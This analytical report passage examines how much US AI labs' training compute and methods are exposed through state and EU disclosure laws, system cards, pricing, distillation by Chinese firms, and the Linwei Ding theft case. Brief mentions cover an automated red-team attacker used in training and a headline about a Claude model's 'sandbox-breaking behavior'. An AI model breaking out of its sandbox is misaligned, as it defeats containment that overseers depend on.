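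The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law imposes most of the same duties. Registration begins in January 2027, and the duty to publish a safety framework begins in January 2028. The state will publish a list of registered companies, and the risk summaries in model reports must be machine-readable, which would make them slightly easier to collect in bulk.

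Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to view this material on its premises and without taking notes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

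If state officials ask for the report, the company can still make the redactions that the law permits, so a private auditor may learn more about the company than the state that ordered the audit does. Even the auditor may not see a list of clusters, because the audit checks compliance with duties that barely involve hardware.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four laws that expressly requires a developer to record its training compute. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to keep technical documentation that includes the model's parameter count, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. Some open models are exempt. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, but they have to keep trade secrets confidential.

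An official who knew a run's compute and training time could work out its average computing speed, and from that roughly how many chips it used. European officials can demand figures about an American training run that none of the three American states requires companies to report.

The public gets a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for this summary includes the main data sources and the approximate amount of each type of data. It has three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so most frontier models probably fall in the top band.

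A rival who also knew a model's parameter count could use that band to estimate its minimum training compute. For a trillion-parameter model in the top band, the minimum would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But closed labs rarely disclose parameter counts, and the top band has no upper limit, so the summary alone isn't enough for a useful estimate.

The act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will, which may be long before release. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include their compute.

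| Law | What the public sees | What only officials or auditors see |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, anonymized information on incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use, individual incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same, plus contact details |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as New York, plus redacted audit reports | The same, plus unredacted documents (auditor only) |
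| EU AI Act, general-purpose models since August 2025 | Summary of training data, list of models with systemic risk | Parameters, training compute, training time, energy use |

### What the compute threshold reveals

A company that registers in New York as a large frontier developer has presumably trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Registration is better evidence of such training than a published safety framework, because companies can publish a framework voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Large developers share the cost of running the state office, so a company has little reason to register and pay unless the law covers it.

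But 10²⁶ is a low threshold for the best-equipped labs. Reaching it takes about 1.4 million H100-days at 40% utilization. A developer could do that in 90 days with 16,000 H100s, or in less than six days with the 255,000 H100-equivalents in the first two Abilene buildings. Grok 4 used about five times the threshold. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2027 will use more than 100 times the threshold, and readers of the list will not be able to tell them from a run that barely passed it.

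For companies such as OpenAI and Google, the list would confirm what outsiders already know. It could reveal more about a newcomer, because the law applies once training begins and the company may register before it has released anything. The list could reveal each newcomer only once, and the registration doesn't name a model.

A company's absence from the list is harder to interpret, because a startup with billions of dollars in funding but little revenue could train a model far above the threshold without having to register. It would still have to publish the short report when it released the model, but companies also publish reports on smaller models, so a report alone doesn't show that a model passed 10²⁶.

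An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have told a rival little more. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the law originally covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute. At $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $69 million, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to around 1.4 × 10²⁶.

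### What companies published under SB 53

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic says its framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. For each risk, it has a tiered system for judging how capable a model is. A company can describe these risks and tiers without disclosing how many chips it has.

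The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It criticized the frameworks for "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation and may be a harsh judge, complains that the companies disclose and commit to too little.

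No company is known to have disclosed its training compute, a chip count or the location of a cluster in a document published under SB 53. The evidence for this is partly indirect. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, although later models have very probably used more compute. If a developer had stated a larger figure in its 2026 reports, Epoch AI would probably have recorded it.

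Some safety frameworks have mentioned compute, but as a ratio. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised new tests whenever a model's "effective compute", which also accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. Google DeepMind aimed in its first framework, from 2024, to test after every sixfold increase. A rival who knew that a company had run such a test might guess that its newest model had at least four or six times the effective compute of the previous one. But the company might have tested early, and the ratio is useless without the previous model's compute.

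### The federal rule that Trump revoked

For a little over a year, the federal government required AI companies to give it some of the information that the state laws leave out. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act. Any developer training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of safety tests, who held the model weights, and how those weights were protected. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

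The order also required anyone who had or acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Reaching that speed takes 50,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic, or about 100,000 using 16-bit. Either way, the first two Abilene buildings and Colossus 2 would have been far above the threshold.

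In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it never finalized the regulation. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Because the reports had been confidential, revoking the order deprived the US government of information without making anything less visible to China.

There is no public sign that another federal requirement has replaced it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government's stated goal is a national framework that would override the state laws. Until one exists, the federal government depends on securities filings, companies that voluntarily let the Commerce Department test their models, and what the states pass along. California and Illinois may send it reports of safety incidents. New York may also share the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

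Federal officials can ask a company for more information, and agencies that buy AI services may learn more as customers. But an official without such access who wants to know how many chips are in a particular building has to use much the same filings, permits and satellite images as an analyst in Beijing.

### Do the laws help a rival?

Some companies argue that transparency laws expose their secrets to competitors. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a different law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The complaint has some force against AB 2013, because the law has no general exception for trade secrets and a lab's choice of data is part of its methods. A Chinese lab could learn more from a good description of a data mix than from another American safety policy.

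The argument is much weaker against SB 53 and the laws modeled on it. They don't require companies to publish training methods, and companies can redact trade secrets. Much of the material was already public. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice.

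Securities filings have revealed far more about hardware than safety frameworks have. SpaceX's S-1, for example, disclosed details of the hardware at Colossus 2. People worried about what China can learn from mandatory disclosure therefore have more reason to object to prospectuses than to safety frameworks.

The safety laws carry some smaller risks. Published risk assessments can show a rival what a model can do. A framework has to describe how the company protects its unreleased weights, and careless wording could help someone steal them. Illinois requires the audit report to list the people who worked on the audit. Unless the company redacts their names from the published copy, a foreign intelligence service could use it to find people who have seen a lab's internal documents.

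The confidential reports create another risk because they put sensitive information in state offices. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan presents the platform as secure, and using it would spare other states from building their own. It would also give more officials access to the reports, and a spy would need to compromise only one official to get them.

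These laws could later require developers to publish more. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. New York's office can consider new publication requirements without waiting for the legislature. But if either state made developers publish their training compute, a company could still try to redact the figure as a trade secret.

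## What closed US labs reveal about their training runs

OpenAI once published its training compute, though no law required it to. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Readers could check the total by multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six, which gives 3.15 × 10²³.

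OpenAI stopped disclosing the main details of its training runs in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. The report does include a chart, plotted against compute, in which OpenAI predicts GPT-4's performance from much smaller test models. OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see how small the test models were in comparison, but not how much compute GPT-4 took.

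### Two system cards from September 2026

Closed labs now describe a new model mainly in its system card, a long document about safety tests that comes out with the model. Two appeared in the first three days of September 2026. One was OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The other was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The sections on training contain the following:

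| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "Diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information | Public internet data, public and private datasets, data generated by other models |
| Collection and cleaning | A "data processing pipeline" | A web crawler called ClaudeBot, then removal of duplicates and other filtering |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers | Fine-tuning toward the values in Anthropic's published "constitution" |
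| Knowledge cutoff | Not given | June 2026 |
| Parameters, tokens, chips, compute, length of the run | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long. Less than one page describes the training data and process, while 27 pages assess the model's welfare. Anthropic released the card for the next version in November, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between its training summary and the earlier ones.

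The cards name some methods. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make models disobey their instructions. It also writes that it changed the mix of pretraining data to improve the model's behavior. A Chinese lab could learn the general ideas but would have to work out the details itself.

Outside testers sometimes reveal things that a system card doesn't. Shortly before thezvi's post, METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. According to thezvi, the estimate refers to an internal model called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, is a version of Model 3. A rival could learn from this that Anthropic was already using another, apparently newer model, but not how large it was.

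The summary of training data that EU law requires is more useful than the card. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts every type of data used in the highest band: over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. It also states that Astra is not a fine-tune or modification of an earlier model. Labs often improve an existing model and give it a new version number, in which case most of the compute went into the older model, but Astra needed its own training run. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under earlier models, which is less definite but probably also means that the model was not built from an earlier one.

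The dates in OpenAI's summary give a rough idea of when training ended. OpenAI's web crawl continued until about May 2026, and the company collected other data as late as August 6, four weeks before the release. If OpenAI used the newest data, it was still training in August. But this may have been a short final stage, and the summary doesn't include a start date for training.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data. An estimate based on Astra's parameters and tokens would leave out the computing power used to generate that data.

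### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have been grading AI companies on disclosure since 2023. The latest edition of their index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and scores each company on 100 indicators. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers choose the indicators and companies, collect information, score it, and then discuss the results with the companies.

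The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of the 23 agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74% of those contacted the year before. Anthropic prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers collected its information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

The average score was 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than in 2024. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Part of the decline may come from a harder test, because the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for others. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also notes this.

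Scores for individual subjects are more informative about training runs than the totals. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Midjourney and the French developer Mistral scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training data and training compute. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

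A rival would find the environmental information particularly useful, because a run's energy use is closely related to its compute. The rival could estimate the compute without knowing how many chips the run used or for how long. Suppose a company disclosed that a run's computing equipment had used 200 gigawatt-hours. At Colossus 2, each chip accounts for about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, so on the same hardware the run would have taken 93 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

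The index is a poor guide to how much outsiders know about a company's hardware. xAI shares the lowest score, but Musk's posts and the SpaceX prospectus have since made its chips better documented than those of any other closed lab.

### From half a year of spending to one model

Without a figure from the lab, an analyst can start from its accounts. Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 3 billion H100-equivalent hours at $2 an hour. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the calculation is:

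3 × 10⁹ hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is a ceiling for all of Anthropic's training and research over six months, including failed experiments and its own use of Claude. (If Anthropic did all of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling would be twice as high.) A single training run could have used a tenth of the total or half of it. The price per hour is also uncertain:

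| Price per H100-equivalent hour | All research | A run that took a tenth | A run that took half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| $2 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| $4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The largest run in the table is 20 times the size of the smallest, or 33 times if utilization can be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The smallest is less than half the size of Grok 4's run, and the largest is more than eight times its size.

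Even with audited spending and a published price per chip-hour, the estimate for a single run would vary fivefold depending on the share of spending attributed to it. The lower share is probably more accurate, because Anthropic trains several models a year and, if it resembles OpenAI in 2024, uses most of its research compute for experiments.

### The number of chips behind Astra

OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra in conversation than in its system card. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company's statement that the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

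The supplier, Nvidia, disclosed the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* relays a post in which Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named the company's Grace Blackwell systems, which link 72 chips in a rack. The unit in the headline is correct. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also told the newsletter Stratechery that the run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article at one point mistakenly gives Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks, which would be 7.2 million chips, or about 18 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

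If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100s, almost exactly the computing capacity Epoch AI found in the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene. OpenAI has other sites in Texas, but Abilene is the most likely one. If the run took place there, it could have filled both buildings.

With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the cluster would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 5.2 × 10²⁶ over a 30-day run and 2.1 × 10²⁷ over a 120-day run. With 16-bit arithmetic, both totals would be half as large, so the full range is 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁷, a factor of eight. Outsiders can make a better estimate for Astra from a remark to reporters than they can for any Claude model from audited accounts. Knowing the length of the run would narrow the range, but OpenAI is not known to have disclosed it.

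The amount of training data doesn't help narrow down the model's size. If Astra took 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and OpenAI used at least 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives a maximum of 27 trillion parameters, which is far too high to rule out any plausible size. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model generates much of its own training data during it.

Astra's training probably used more compute than Grok 4's, since it would have passed Grok 4's total in only 29 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 58 days with 16-bit. Grok 4 still ranks first for training compute in Epoch AI's records because Epoch has published no higher estimate for any 2026 model, including Astra and the new Claude models.

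### When a newer model takes less compute

A lab may train a new flagship model on less compute than the last one. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Labs train a model in two stages. In pretraining, which used to take most of the compute, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, the lab teaches it to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems step by step. GPT-4.5 was a very large model with an expensive pretraining run. For GPT-5, OpenAI apparently used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, where extra compute was then bringing larger improvements.

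Some invented numbers show how this can reduce the total. If the first model takes 100 units of compute for pretraining and 5 for post-training, it takes 105 in all. If its successor takes 30 units for each stage, it takes only 60. The lab has used six times as much compute for post-training and may well have a better model, but the total is more than 40% lower.

OpenAI's data centers were growing throughout this period. An analyst who watched the construction and assumed that the next model would use all the new chips would have concluded that training compute had risen, when it had actually fallen. GPT-5's better test scores would have reinforced this error.

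Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because once labs had scaled up reinforcement learning, they would need larger runs to improve their models further. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run is consistent with that prediction.

### What prices and speeds say about size

Anyone who can use a model can measure how fast it writes, and its price is public. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40. Larger models cost more to run and usually write more slowly, so speed and price both give some indication of a model's size.

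Speed depends on size because the chips have to read parameters from memory for every token they write. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" ones count:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second from memory. If a model has 200 billion active parameters stored in one byte each, that server can generate at most about 134 tokens per second for one user. An analyst who measured half that speed might conclude that the model had 400 billion active parameters. But the company could be serving many users at once from the same chips, which lowers its costs but slows the output for each user. It could also be using different chips, or a small helper model that drafts text for the large one to check.

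A model's speed is only a loose guide to its size, because companies sell the same model at different speeds. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra writes up to twice as fast for twice the price. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast, also for twice the price. Someone who didn't know which mode they had measured could therefore misjudge the model's size by a factor of 2.5. Fable 5.2 is also up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, which might mean a smaller model, better software or newer chips.

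A model's price can set a ceiling on its size if the company isn't selling at a loss. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. Chips typically have lower utilization when they write text than when they train a model, so this estimate assumes 10%. At $2 an hour, the $50 price of a million tokens rents an H100 for 25 hours, enough for 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A model with 4.5 trillion active parameters could write a million tokens with that much computation. If four-fifths of the price went to profit and other costs, the estimate would be 900 billion. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's profit margin on Astra, so they can't choose between the two estimates.

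Even an exact parameter count would not give the training compute, because outsiders would still have to guess the number of tokens.

### Distillation

Access to a model is more useful for copying what it can do. In distillation, a developer sends another model a large number of questions, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. This is common and often legitimate. OpenAI did something similar when it trained Astra on material from its own older models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of use.

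In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The US government made a broader accusation that September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation) name six Chinese companies. They write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms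 are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarizes the advisory, including the details about Z.AI:

| Company | Main US models | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agents, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and many others | Mathematics and software engineering, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
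| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American labs restrict access from China, so the companies reach the models through a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. The agencies advise labs to look for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human would take, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

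China has rejected the accusation, but it would presumably have done so whether or not the accusation was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way. The American side also has an interest in the accusation, which supports tighter export controls and suggests that Chinese companies couldn't have caught up on their own.

The advisory has its own weaknesses. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but the period would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download for free. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists of models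 carefully, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. Anthropic had reported similar campaigns from its own records.

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, though the amount of text involved is small. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text OpenAI used for Astra. But a small amount of good material can have a large effect in post-training, where a model learns how to reason and write code, so the low volume doesn't prove the agencies wrong.

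The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for that data. At the same assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, its 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 750 million tokens, which would cost less than $40,000 even at Astra's output price. The agencies have a better argument if they mean the research that American labs had to pay for before their models could give those answers.

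### Are the answers from the model they seem to be from?

What a released model can do is by far the easiest part of a closed lab's work for Chinese analysts to observe. They only need to run a few thousand test questions through the model or read the scores in the launch announcement.

Attempts to stop distillation may make it harder for China to judge what American models can do. The agencies recommend that labs subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of their reasoning, or send those users' requests to a weaker model without telling them. A Chinese researcher who tests an American model through a transfer station might then underestimate the model.

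Anthropic already substitutes one model for another in some cases as official policy. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic supplies an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Someone who tests Fable in these fields is therefore partly testing older models. Mythos answers such requests itself, but Anthropic mostly limits access to vetted organizations. As a result, ordinary access gives the least clear view of the abilities that would most worry a foreign government, and no view of models that a lab uses only internally.

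### Why the answers don't reveal the training

A model's answers depend on its final parameters and the instructions it receives. Many different training runs could produce models that give much the same answers, so no one can work out from the answers which chips the lab used, how many days training took or the order in which the lab used its data.

A Chinese lab that collected a million of Claude's solutions to programming problems could train its own model to write similar ones. It couldn't see the attempts that failed during Claude's training, the tests Anthropic used to grade them, or how much of the compute went into practice on programming problems. It also couldn't see the ideas Anthropic tried and abandoned, which may have cost more to test than the one that worked.

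The model's step-by-step reasoning is the closest thing to an exception, which is why the agencies list extracting it among the more advanced techniques. It shows how the model breaks up a problem and when it checks its work, and another model can learn these habits from it. But the reasoning doesn't reveal the grading system the lab used in reinforcement learning to produce those habits.

Asking the model about its training doesn't help much either. The model has only the information about its training that its developer included in the data or instructions, and the rest of its answer may be made up.

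A company that relies on copied answers has to collect new ones when a better model comes out. According to the agencies, Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2, then collected a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. To build the next model without copying again, Moonshot would need the training code and the grading tests, or an employee who had worked on them.

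## Staff movement, stolen documents and spying

Someone who has worked on an American lab's training code can lawfully take a job at a Chinese lab. Most of the leading US labs have their headquarters in California, where the law voids almost every agreement that bars an employee from joining a competitor. Departing researchers may not take documents or use their old employer's trade secrets, but they may use the skills and general knowledge they gained on the job.

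### Researchers who move to Chinese labs

Two well-known researchers left US companies for Chinese ones in 2025. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind who had spent about 17 years at Google, joined ByteDance to lead basic research in its AI division, Seed. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user), went to Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist that December. Neither man is known to have taken anything confidential.

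Labs seldom publish their failed experiments, but their researchers remember them. According to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that foreign spies are mainly after knowledge about algorithms, sometimes only a few lines of code. Someone who wrote those lines could probably write them again, but nobody could memorize a whole frontier model or the code that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, and the training code is far too long.

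Former employees may also remember figures that system cards leave out. For example, outsiders can't estimate the compute behind GPT-6 Astra precisely, mainly because they don't know how long the training run took. A former employee could reveal that in a single remark. Doing so would normally break a confidentiality agreement, but the former employer would struggle to find out.

Such figures go out of date quickly. Yao left OpenAI about a year before it released Astra, so he remembers its hardware from when the operation was much smaller. A sense of which ideas are worth testing stays useful for longer, and is presumably what Tencent and ByteDance wanted.

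Chinese labs may also depend less on returning researchers than these two hires suggest. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was committed by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the case in detail. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centers. On May 21, 2022, he began copying internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This method kept Google from noticing right away, and he continued until spring 2023.

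Sources differ on how much was taken because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* mentions more than 500 files, while the indictment gives more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports the government's later count of 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, and 105 of those documents allegedly contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of "more than two thousand pages". This probably refers to the 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each.

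Ding had ties to two Chinese companies and did not tell Google about either. The first was Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that worked on software to speed up machine learning. About three weeks after Ding's first upload, Rongshu's chief executive emailed him about a job as chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China and took part in meetings with Rongshu's investors.

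By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing large AI clusters, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program. He pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing that November. A company document from the same week mentions its experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

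Google had missed Ding's earlier uploads, but it noticed when he uploaded more files to a second account on December 2, 2023, while in China. On December 8, he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on December 14 and resigned on December 26.

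Google learned about Ding's Beijing pitch on December 29, then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security cameras had recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and found him guilty on all 14 counts.

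Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labeled confidential material inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees who needed them for work. Both accounts could be true, since most of the documents Ding copied were not among the 105. The defense also told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of the material.

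### Did he mean to help the Chinese government?

On August 20, 2026, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He let the seven theft convictions stand.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They had several documents that pointed this way:

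- a November 2023 presentation in which Ding cited Chinese government policies on AI
- his application that December to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level
- a Zhisuan memo, also from December, which named government agencies and universities as intended customers

The Justice Department added that the trial evidence showed Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities, one of them with an AI supercomputer.

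The problem was that all three documents came at least six months after the last of the main uploads. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from contacts in November what Ding had intended the previous spring. Prosecutors responded that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state support. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same documents a second time by moving them to another device.

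*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes from the case that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he was working for a government. Ineptitude is less useful for judging whether he actually was, because sloppy technique has exposed many real Chinese agents, according to a November 2026 article in Mint.

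Ding's remaining convictions establish that he stole Google's trade secrets, but not that he did it for Beijing. The acquittal doesn't rule that out, because it means only that the evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Justice Department is appealing, so a higher court could restore the jury's verdict. That verdict would still be about Ding's intent, since the crime does not require the foreign government to receive anything. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that any Chinese agency received any of the stolen documents.

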